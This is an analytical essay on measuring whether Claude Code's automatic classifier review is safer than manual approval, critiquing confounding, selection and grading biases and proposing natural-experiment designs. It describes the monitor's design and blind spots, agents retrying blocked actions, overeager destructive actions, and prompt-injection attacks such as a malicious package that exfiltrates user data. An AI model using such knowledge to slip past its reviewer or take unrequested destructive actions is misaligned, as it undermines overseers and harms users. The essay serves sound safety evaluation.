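The solution is P = 800 and S = 200, as in the original table. The same calculation for harmful sessions gives 40 and 1, and repeating these calculations for automatic approval recovers the rest of the table. The correction works only if the directory name is equally accurate for manual and automatic sessions and for harmful and harmless ones. It would fail if people were more likely to label a directory as production after an accident there.

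Other methods use two or more proxies and don't require their accuracy to be known. Taufiq describes the usual procedure as a two-stage regression. The first stage models how the proxies relate to the action, and the second uses that model to estimate the action's effect on the outcome. In the standard version, one proxy may be related to the action but must not directly affect the outcome. The other may be related to the outcome, but the action must not affect it. Both must also vary enough with the missing cause to distinguish its values. Taufiq notes that the available proxies often don't meet these conditions. In agent logs, anything recorded after the session starts may not meet them, because the approval mode can change which files the agent opens and what the user says. The user's first prompt is a better candidate, if the log keeps its text.

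### Agents that act on reversed comparisons

An agent could make the same mistake as an analyst if it used past logs to choose actions. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) tested this with simulated decisions, such as whether to restart a service or add a database index. In 840 of the 1,890 cases, a hidden cause was strong enough to make harmful actions look beneficial in the log and beneficial ones look harmful. About 45% of the actions in these cases were harmful.

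A gate that approved actions when the logged comparison favoured them let through a harmful action in 28.3% of the 840 cases. It made no mistakes in the other 1,050 cases, where confounding was moderate. In a separate test that varied the strength of the hidden cause, the gate let through a harmful action in 0% of cases at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, 5.1% at 2.0, 30.5% at 2.5 and 45.6% at 4.0. Errors rose abruptly because confounding changes a yes-or-no decision only when it is large enough to reverse the sign of the comparison. A company whose gate worked well on one set of tasks would therefore have little warning before it failed on another.

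CIVeX, Rovai's proposed checker, starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. If the graph shows that an action's effect can be identified from the log, CIVeX estimates the effect and approves the action only if the lower confidence limit is not negative. Otherwise it calls for an experiment, if the action is cheap and reversible, or takes no action. It approved no harmful actions in the 1,890 cases. In the 840 cases with reversed comparisons, it approved a beneficial action 39.4% of the time.

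Rovai also gave the graph and a summary of the data to language models. When Claude Opus 4.7 was limited to a one-word verdict, it approved harmful actions in 10.2% of the reversed cases. When it was given worked examples and allowed to reason, it approved no harmful actions in the cases tested, but it approved only 20.0% of the beneficial ones.

CIVeX's success in the reversed cases depended entirely on experiments. When Rovai removed that option, CIVeX declined every action. The experiments were also idealised, since the simulator supplied randomised data whenever CIVeX requested it. Rovai reports that CIVeX also made no false approvals on real data from an online fashion shop, and takes this as confirmation that the result carries over to production logs. But the outcome there was whether people clicked on recommended items, which is very different from an agent changing a database.

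The guarantee against harmful actions also assumes that the graph is correct, and in these tests the graph marked any hidden cause that was present. Rovai tested some incorrect graphs, but they wrongly marked recorded causes as hidden, which only made CIVeX more cautious. Omitting a hidden cause from the graph is more dangerous. A company that didn't know task type was missing from its log would make this error, and CIVeX would then treat the comparison of 4.1% with 2.4% as sound.

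## Did automatic review make Claude Code safer than manual approval?

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, so that software rather than the user approves the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence for the change, including a comparison of real sessions, an experiment with paid testers, and attacks staged with outside firms. The company says automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure.

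The experiment is strong evidence that the software catches far more of the clearly dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts do. The comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence about harm, because it covers only sessions a safety system had already flagged.

### The two modes

In manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests before Claude Code can make them. Auto mode gives this job to a second model, called the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without any review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, the classifier reviews the action again, reasoning in writing.

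The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

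Switching from manual approval to auto mode changes more than the reviewer. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that auto mode also suspends any broad rules the user has written to let commands run without a prompt, and nudges Claude to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. A comparison of the two modes therefore measures the combined effect of these changes and the new reviewer.

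Manual mode also doesn't always require manual approval. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a third mode, which bypasses almost all permission checks. Anthropic intended auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise bypass the checks, and calls it "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The new default could therefore make Claude Code safer on average but less safe for its most careful users.

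### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether automatic review made Claude Code safer. If 97% of the proposed commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex, its coding agent, in which a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests but denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. So a reviewer can approve nearly everything and still be selective. The high rejection rate for plans isn't much help either,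 since people can reject a plan they dislike even if it isn't dangerous.

Finding out whether people are paying attention requires showing them commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this in its experiment and also tried to measure harm in real use.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of harm, with 0 for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for production-level damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

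At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manual sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of automatic sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. Separating out requested harms was a good decision, because counting them would have mixed the effect of the safeguard with differences in what people asked for. For example, a user who orders the agent to delete a database may get the same damage in either mode.

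Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. But bias is probably a bigger problem than sampling error, since the gap could come from who chose each mode, what got a session flagged, or how the model graded it.

### Who chose automatic review

Users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic reports no adjustment for differences between the users of each mode. Its own records show some of these differences. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) show that auto mode opened to Max subscribers in mid-April, but only with Opus 4.7, then its strongest coding model. Pro subscribers got access in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic. Most of the sessions probably came from these two plans, because individuals can allow data use with a setting, whereas business data is excluded unless the customer has chosen to provide it (Anthropic, *Data policies*).

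In the first weeks of the comparison, most automatic sessions probably came from Max subscribers using Opus 4.7, while the manual sessions could have come from either plan and from older models. If Opus 4.7 made fewer dangerous mistakes than the older models, auto mode would look safer even if the classifier did nothing.

The kind of work could matter more. When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for the sessions that could damage production systems, as in the earlier example of production and sandbox work.

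For a ratio of 2.6, the E-value is about 4.7, so an unmeasured cause would need links of about that strength to both the mode and the harm to explain the whole gap. Access to production systems could easily be such a cause. If only sessions with that access can do production-level damage, it would need to be only 2.6 times as common in manual sessions to explain the gap. For example, if 63% of the flagged manual sessions and 24% of the flagged automatic ones had production access, and a tenth of the sessions with access caused serious harm in either mode, the rates of serious harm would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%.

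The gap at lower severities is some evidence against this explanation, because an agent can overwrite a file without touching production. Other differences between users could have hidden part of auto mode's benefit. People who want an agent to work for hours have a reason to choose auto mode, and longer sessions give the agent more chances to do damage. Some adopters had previously bypassed the checks, so they may be less cautious than people who stayed with manual approval.

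Sessions can also change mode partway through. Auto mode hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, and the sessions where this happens are likely to be ones where the agent keeps attempting something risky. Anthropic doesn't explain how it classified mixed sessions. If it counted them as manual, the manual results would include some of auto mode's worst sessions, making auto mode look safer by comparison.

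### What gets a session flagged

Even if Anthropic had assigned the modes at random, comparing only flagged sessions could give the wrong answer. The figures of 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, and a user needs to know the risk across all sessions. The two are connected as follows:

P(harm) = P(flagged) × P(harm | flagged) + P(not flagged) × P(harm | not flagged)

Anthropic published P(harm | flagged) for each mode but not P(flagged), the share of sessions that the pipeline flagged. The counts below are invented but match the published percentages. For simplicity, the pipeline in this example flags every harmful session, so the second term is zero.

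| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful sessions | 63 | 72 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.63% | 0.72% |

Automatic sessions cause more harm in this example, although the harmful share of flagged sessions is less than half as large. This happens because the pipeline flags automatic sessions three times as often, which adds many harmless sessions to the flagged automatic group. When the pipeline flags every harmful session, as it does here, auto mode is worse overall if its sessions are flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If the pipeline flagged only 500 automatic sessions, 12 of them would be harmful, for an overall rate of 0.12%, and auto mode would be much safer than one would infer from the published figures.

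The pipeline might flag automatic sessions more often if it treats a block by the classifier as a reason for review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at the payroll company Gusto, roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. Some blocks are false alarms, and manual sessions have no equivalent. Longer sessions also contain more actions that could trigger a flag. But if the pipeline responds only to dangerous attempts, and agents make these equally often in both modes, it would flag both modes at similar rates. The lower share of harm in automatic sessions would then reflect successful blocking.

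Anthropic doesn't describe what triggers a flag in this pipeline. Its *Is my data used for model training?* mentions conversations flagged for safety review in connection with enforcing its usage policy. If this is the same pipeline, the flagged sessions may include many cases of suspected misuse, such as hacking attempts, and relatively few ordinary accidents.

The E-value does not cover this problem, because it concerns common causes of the mode and the harm, and flagging happens after the user has chosen a mode. Even if a coin flip had assigned the modes in the invented example, leaving no confounder, a comparison of the flagged sessions would still give the wrong answer about which mode is safer.

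Epidemiologists have separate bounds for selection. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, studied how far a risk ratio in a selected group can be from the true ratio in the whole population. One of their results fits this case. If flagged sessions are more dangerous than unflagged ones in both modes, selection can inflate the ratio by at most the factor by which flagging raises the risk among manual sessions:

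(harm rate in flagged manual sessions) / (harm rate in unflagged manual sessions)

Selection could explain the whole gap only if this factor is at least 2.6. It almost certainly is, because a flag that didn't pick out dangerous sessions would be useless. With the detector in the earlier example, which caught 80% of harmful sessions and cleared 99% of harmless ones, harm was more than 360 times as common in flagged sessions as in unflagged ones. So the bound can't rule out selection as an explanation. The number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged would be far more helpful than this bound, and Anthropic could presumably publish both from records it already has.

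### Whether the grading treats both modes alike

The model that graded the sessions will have made some mistakes. If it missed the same share of harms in both modes, both percentages would be too low but their ratio would be right. The ratio would be wrong if the model missed a larger share in one mode than in the other.

In most of the dangerous actions that Anthropic examined and the classifier had wrongly allowed, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a codebase), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's grader may have tended to make the same mistake, because it also had to judge whether the user had asked for an action. If so, it would have counted many of the harms that got past the classifier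 as requested and left them out of the 2.4%.

If the grader missed 10% of unrequested harms in manual sessions and 60% in automatic ones, for example, the true shares would be 7% and 6%, and the gap would nearly disappear. The bias could also run in the other direction, because the user in a manual session approved the harmful command at a prompt, and a grader might wrongly treat this click as an explicit request. Anthropic could check for both errors by having people grade a sample of sessions from each mode with all signs of the mode removed, but it reports no such check.

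Together, these biases could make the flagged comparison badly wrong even if none of them is large. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, show that the worst-case distortions from confounding, selection and misclassification multiply. If each inflated the ratio by 38%, together they would turn no difference into a ratio of 2.6. The full bound involves seven quantities that describe the strength of the biases, and values of about 1.6 for all seven would be enough to reach that ratio.

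### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's controlled study avoids most of these problems. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

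The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the full table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both reviewers judged the same commands, so neither could have done better by getting easier ones. They agreed on 247 commands, blocking 137 and allowing 110, so only the other 806 (the discordant pairs) can show which reviewer is better. If the reviewers were equally good, each would have been the only one to block about 403 of these. Instead, the classifier alone blocked 800, and the other reviewer alone blocked 6. The classifier's lead is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 73 to 78 if the trials are independent.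 They may not be fully independent, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% block rate depends heavily on which ones they were.

The table also suggests that a second check by reviewers like the testers would add little. The testers stopped 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

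The study shows that the classifier is much better than these testers at detecting the same commands, but it doesn't measure harm in real work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

The study's published results also omit how often each reviewer blocked safe commands, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous one. This probably doesn't explain the classifier's high catch rate, since in other Anthropic data it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff.

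The study also doesn't follow what the agent does next. Harm depends on how many dangerous actions the agent proposes as well as on what share get through. The testers let through 86.4% and the classifier 11.0%. If those rates held in real use, auto mode would cause as much harm as manual approval only if its agents proposed nearly eight times as many dangerous actions. Auto mode's nudge to keep working without asking questions might lead agents to propose more, but an eightfold increase seems unlikely.

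Retries could narrow the gap. If an agent tried three versions of a dangerous action, each with an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would get through about 30% of the time. Anthropic instructs Claude to find a safer approach after a block and not try to get around the block, but the experiment didn't test whether Claude follows this instruction.

The experiment makes the flagged comparison more believable, because both point in the same direction and users' choices, flagging or a grader's judgement of consent can't explain the experiment's result. A safeguard that catches many more dangerous commands should reduce harm unless something else offsets the gain. But the experiment isn't evidence for the specific figures of 6.3% and 2.4%, or for the claim that automatic review more than halves serious harm.

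### Better reviewers and harder cases

The 13.6% comes from one group of people using one kind of prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) with a conventional prompt. With a prompt designed to make the consequences clear, they approved 29 of 120 (24.2%), so they stopped about three-quarters of the unsafe requests. Approval of legitimate requests fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%.

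Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The new design also beat a chronological list of the same facts by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed from Anthropic's, but they do show that human review can be much better than 13.6%, and that a fair test of manual approval would include a well-designed prompt.

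The classifier also does worse on some real cases than on the planted commands. It missed 17% of real overeager actions, but there were only 52 cases, so the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect. Some of the actions are in the set because a person caught them, so it also can't be used to compare the classifier with people.

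*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test from April 2026, found a much higher miss rate. It used 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the level of risk was not, and evaluated 253 actions that changed something. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of these (36.8%) were edits that auto mode allows without calling the classifier. Agents often made such edits when the command-line tool they expected was missing.

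The stress test is compatible with the 17% figure, which describes only how the classifier judged the actions it was given. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests and also counted actions that bypassed the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can review them afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. This works well for ordinary source code, but less well for a configuration file that another system uses immediately. Manual mode would normally have required approval for these edits, although someone who approves nearly every prompt might have approved them anyway.

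### Staged attacks

Anthropic also worked with two outside firms, but their tests don't compare auto mode with manual approval. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more context about the environment it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had been shown. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

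Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But repeats of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the upper limit to about 4%.

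This result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The benefit of automatic review is easier to see in the same firm's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

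The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument about approval fatigue the day after it appeared, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation on prompt injection. He described an attack in which a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch model files before running the package's tests. The tool that fetches the files sends the user's data to the attacker. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this.

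Willison's example is hard for the classifier, which never receives the package's instructions and so has to judge a command that looks like routine setup. Anthropic lists downloading and running code among the actions that auto mode blocks by default. That rule might cover the command, but the classifier would have to recognise that it applies. Willison proposes keeping agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm, a protection that doesn't depend on a person or a classifier noticing the attack.

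### More pull requests

Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, the developers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. The company attributes this to agents working longer without interruption. That is plausible, but developers chose auto mode for themselves, and those who write the most code with agents have the most to gain from switching because they see the most approval prompts. One engineer featured by Anthropic had started 2,425 sessions since December. Someone like that would probably have submitted more pull requests than average in either mode.

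Comparing the same developers before and after they switched would remove stable differences between people. The comparison could still mislead if they switched when they started a large project or got access to a better model. Even if auto mode caused the entire 25% increase in pull requests, that increase would measure output, not safety. Total harm would fall only if harm per pull request fell by more than a fifth.

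## Can a change of default or a staged release stand in for an experiment?

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is weak evidence partly because users had chosen their own approval mode. On 14 August 2026, the company made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while sessions on Enterprise plans and through the API kept starting in manual mode until late September. Anthropic didn't pick the plans at random, but most users had no say in when their default changed. Economists call an event like this a natural experiment.

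Several methods can estimate an effect from such an event, and each relies on an assumption instead of random assignment. No published analysis of the August change seems to exist, so the design below is hypothetical and its harm rates are invented.

### Before and after

Suppose harm on the changed plans fell from 5.0 to 4.5 per 1,000 sessions after the switch. To credit the new default with the whole fall, we must assume that nothing else changed the rate. But developers release new models, new users arrive with different tasks, and monitors get better or worse at detecting harm. Recent weeks can also look safer because some harms haven't come to light yet. And companies tend to add safeguards after an unusually bad month, when the next month would probably have been better anyway.

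A before-and-after comparison is much stronger in a laboratory, where experimenters can hold most other conditions fixed. *AIR* (2026) tested a system that writes a new guardrail rule after each incident an agent causes. Over three rounds of similar risky tasks, incidents with a coding agent fell from 54 without rules to 6 and then to 0. The rules are the obvious cause, and new users can't explain the fall. But the later tasks resembled the ones that had led to the rules, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar requests. The incident counts also don't measure how much safe work the rules blocked.

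Anthropic makes a weaker claim from Gusto's deployment, describing the blocks in about 10% of sessions as "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". Anthropic reports no harm rate from before Gusto adopted automatic mode, and no comparison group that went without it. False alarms alone could produce the 10% figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of tool calls, as it did among Anthropic's staff, a session with 26 calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

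### Difference-in-differences

One improvement is to subtract the change in a group that kept the old default. Suppose harm on the other plans rose from 3.0 to 3.1 per 1,000 sessions over the same weeks:

(4.5 − 5.0) − (3.1 − 3.0) = −0.6

The estimated effect of the new default is 0.6 fewer harmful sessions per 1,000. Anything that changed both groups' rates by the same amount does not affect this estimate, nor does any constant difference between the groups, such as the lower starting rate on the other plans.

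The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the new default, harm on the two sets of plans would have changed by the same amount. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) shows how this assumption can fail. It compares software projects that store instructions for AI tools alongside their code with projects that don't, before and after they adopt coding agents. Projects with instructions already had far more activity and more stars (a measure of popularity). The method removes such differences if they are stable, but the paper acknowledges that related engineering practices could still confound the result. For example, a team that writes instructions for its agents may be improving its tests in the same months.

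Trends can also be parallel on one scale but not another. If harm on the other plans had risen from 3.0 to 3.6, an analyst assuming equal changes in points would predict 5.6 on the changed plans and estimate an effect of −1.1. An analyst assuming equal percentage changes would predict 6.0 and estimate −1.5. With the original figures, the choice of scale hardly matters (−0.60 against −0.67).

Data from before the switch can partly test the parallel-trends assumption. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) follows software projects for six months before they adopt an agent and six months after. An analyst of Claude Code could likewise plot the gap between the two sets of plans for the months before August and check whether it was steady. The analyst could also rerun the estimate as if the switch had happened in June, which should give a result near zero. Passing these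 tests makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because it concerns what would have happened after 14 August without the switch.

According to Anthropic, the share of command-line users with a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt was already growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. If that share grew faster among individuals than in large companies, the two groups' harm rates could have diverged even without a change of default.

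The estimate also needs a lot of data. With 100,000 sessions per group in each period, the 95% interval would run from about −1.4 to +0.2, so it would include zero. With a million, it would run from about −0.8 to −0.4. Repeated sessions by the same people would widen both intervals.

### From the default to the mode itself

The −0.6 is the effect of changing the default, averaged over all sessions on the changed plans, including the many that would have run in the same mode anyway. Statisticians call this an intent-to-treat effect. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) interprets its results this way because its data show when a project first used a coding agent, but not how heavily.

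Suppose the new default raised the use of automatic mode by 50 percentage points on the changed plans, while use on the other plans stayed level. If the default affected harm only by moving sessions into automatic mode, the whole −0.6 comes from the half of sessions that moved, and the effect among them is −0.6 / 0.5 = −1.2 per 1,000.

This is the method of instrumental variables. An instrument is something that shifts a choice and has no other route to the outcome. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the timing of firms' contract reviews in a similar way. It compares firms reviewed earlier with firms reviewed later, and estimates the effect of timing first on the adoption of GitHub Copilot and then on employment. The calculation for Claude Code needs parallel trends for both harm and the use of automatic mode, and three further assumptions:

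- The default changed which mode people used. An analyst can check this in the log.
- It affected harm only through the mode. No test can confirm this. Anthropic's announcement told users that testers had stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and some people who kept manual approval may have started reading prompts more carefully.
- It drove nobody away from automatic mode. This seems likely, although a few users may have reacted to the change by saving manual mode as their default.

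If use of automatic mode had risen by 10 percentage points on the other plans, the change of default would account for only a 40-point rise on the changed plans, and the estimate would be −0.6 / 0.4 = −1.5. This calculation also assumes that automatic mode has the same effect on both sets of customers.

The −1.2 applies only to sessions whose mode the default changed. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a command-line option or a saved setting overrides the built-in default. The estimate therefore mostly excludes the quarter of interactive sessions that started with almost all checks bypassed, as well as the sessions of people who had saved manual mode. So the natural experiment would reveal little about people who bypass the checks, the main users Anthropic had in mind.

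### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series follows one group over many dates and looks for a break when the change arrives. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used it to study how an online community for people with AI companions reacted to the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The usual model is

rate at time t = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date of the change, and "after" is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope.

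The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at t₀. Suppose harm on the changed plans had been falling by 0.1 per 1,000 sessions each week and reached 5.0 just before the switch. Five weeks later it would have been 4.5 even without the new default. If the observed rate is also 4.5, the before-and-after comparison would make the default appear to have reduced harm by 0.5, while the time series would show no effect.

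False dates are a useful check here too, as is a group that the change didn't reach. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared treated and untreated countries. After the platform began testing an AI feature, the trend in measures such as word count turned upwards more sharply in the countries with the test than in the others. The results agreed with those from difference-in-differences and synthetic control, which compares the treated group with a weighted mix of untreated units that matches its past. The researchers dated the break to the start of testing because the full launch came six months later.

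For Claude Code, the jump would be spread out over time even though the official date is exact, because users needed a recent version of the software and a session straight after an upgrade could still start in manual mode. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) illustrates the problem with simulated data from a company that told its developers to use AI. Each developer's output jumps on adoption, but they adopt at different times, so average output rises only gradually around the date of the order.

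That study therefore aligns the data by each developer's adoption date. Doing the same for automatic mode would let users' choices about when to switch affect the comparison again. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) has this problem in its study of Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot's command-line tool in the week of 5 January 2026. It uses 461 days of earlier data and a control group that never used either tool to estimate what these engineers would have produced without the tools. The long history protects well against stable differences between the groups, but it helps little if engineers tried the tools that week because they had a large project ahead.

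### What else changed between August and October

The August switch avoids that particular problem, but Anthropic made many other changes in the following weeks. The Anthropic (2026) changelog for Claude Code includes these:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Prompts for shell commands offer a one-key switch to automatic mode | Manual sessions where automatic mode is available |
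| 28 August | Default model becomes Opus 5 | Enterprise plans billed by seat |
| 1 September | Classifier gets a new rule against escaping containment | Automatic mode |
| 22 September | Default model changes from Sonnet to Opus | Pro and Team Standard |
| 25 September | Sessions start in automatic mode | Other companies' clouds, or telemetry off |
| 28 September | Sessions start in automatic mode | All remaining plans |

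The changes of 26 and 28 August affect the comparison group. If the one-key offer led Enterprise users to adopt automatic mode, or if Opus 5 made fewer dangerous mistakes than their previous default, there would be less harm on the Enterprise plans and the estimate would understate the benefit of the new default. The model change on 22 September could make the estimate overstate that benefit, because it improved the default model on two of the changed plans. An analyst could avoid this second problem by using only Max and Team Premium, which already defaulted to Opus. The cleanest comparison covers only the twelve days from 14 to 25 August, and many users had probably not received the new default by then.

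The period before the switch has problems too. Anthropic announced the change on 7 August and stopped charging for the classifier on the affected plans the same day, so some people may have switched early. The "before" data should therefore end on 6 August. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) also reports that part of a command's text could no longer be hidden from the approval dialog. This fix applied to every plan, but it probably helped most where people still approved commands by hand, so it could still break parallel trends.

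The customers also differ between August and September. August is a holiday month, and work at large companies may pick up in September more than hobby projects do. Comparing the same weeks of 2025 would give some idea of the seasonal difference, but the product and its users have changed a great deal since then.

Teams whose administrators had fixed manual mode as the default offer a better check, because they were on a changed plan but kept the old default. Suppose their harm rate fell from 4.0 to 3.8 while the rate on the other plans rose by 0.1. The same calculation would give an "effect" of −0.3, even though the default never changed for these teams. If whatever caused that difference affected everyone on the changed plans equally, the new default could account for only −0.3 of the original −0.6.

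Users who had saved their own default are less useful for this. Claude Code showed them a one-time offer to switch to automatic mode, and some accepted. Until 28 August, users could apparently accept the offer by accident when they pressed Enter to send a prompt. The analyst should group people by their setting on 6 August, whatever they did later, because regrouping them would make the comparison depend on their own choices again.

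### If the flags changed too

Difference-in-differences can't correct for a change in detection that comes with the safeguard. Suppose every session on the changed plans had been manual, and half became automatic. If monitors catch 80% of harms in manual sessions but 70% in automatic ones, recorded harm would fall from 5.0 to about 4.7 with no change in actual harm, a drop half the size of the estimated effect. If the classifier's blocks trigger extra flags, they would instead make the estimated reduction in harm too small.

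Researchers can fix this by drawing random samples of sessions from both periods, whether or not they were flagged, and grading them with one fixed version of a detector that people have checked in each mode. Anthropic might struggle to do this for the comparison group because the company excludes business data by default.

The unit of measurement can also change in size. If developers replace three short sessions with one long one, harm per session triples even if they do the same work and have the same number of accidents. Measuring harm per user per week would avoid this, provided the amount of work stays about the same.

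Customers who study their own logs have a similar problem, because the recorded fields and events change over time. Anthropic added the permission mode to exported permission decisions only on 15 October, and the customer's plan on 3 November. It introduced a separate event for actions that a safeguard had stopped or flagged on 21 October and withdrew it on 27 October. A chart of those events would show a sudden rise in incidents and then none at all, even if the agents' behavior had not changed.

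### Staged releases and holdouts

After 28 September every plan had the new default, so the original comparison group was gone. Using the early plans as the comparison for Enterprise could hide a real effect, because the early plans may still be changing in response to their own switch. If harm on Enterprise plans fell by 0.3 after the switch, while harm on the early plans fell by a further 0.3 because users were still learning to work in automatic mode, the difference would be zero even if the new default had helped both groups. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* avoids this error by using later adopters as controls only until they adopt.

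A change that a company later reverses can be more informative. On 29 September Anthropic switched some automated runs on other companies' clouds, or with telemetry off, to automatic mode, and on 16 October it switched them back. If harm changed on the first date and returned to its old level on the second, a steady trend could not easily explain both changes. Anthropic may see little of this data, but a customer with its own logs could examine it. The result would not show whether the classifier is better than a person, because usually nobody is there to answer prompts during automated runs.

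A company can get much better evidence from a release if it randomises the order in which customers receive the safeguard, or keeps a randomly chosen group on the old setting for a while. Published examples of either are hard to find for agent safeguards. Anthropic probably had the means to do either in August, since Claude Code already fetches settings from the company's servers that help determine the starting mode. Where colleagues share code, the company would have to randomise whole organisations, because one person's accident can affect everyone on the project.

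Withholding a safeguard probably leaves some users less protected, but releasing it in random order need not delay the release as a whole. Enterprise customers waited about six weeks for the new default anyway. With a 5% holdout, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5.0 to 4.4 harmful sessions per 1,000 would require about 113,000 holdout sessions and 2.2 million others, or more once the analyst allows for repeated sessions by the same users.

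## Can replay and a small experiment repair a confounded log?

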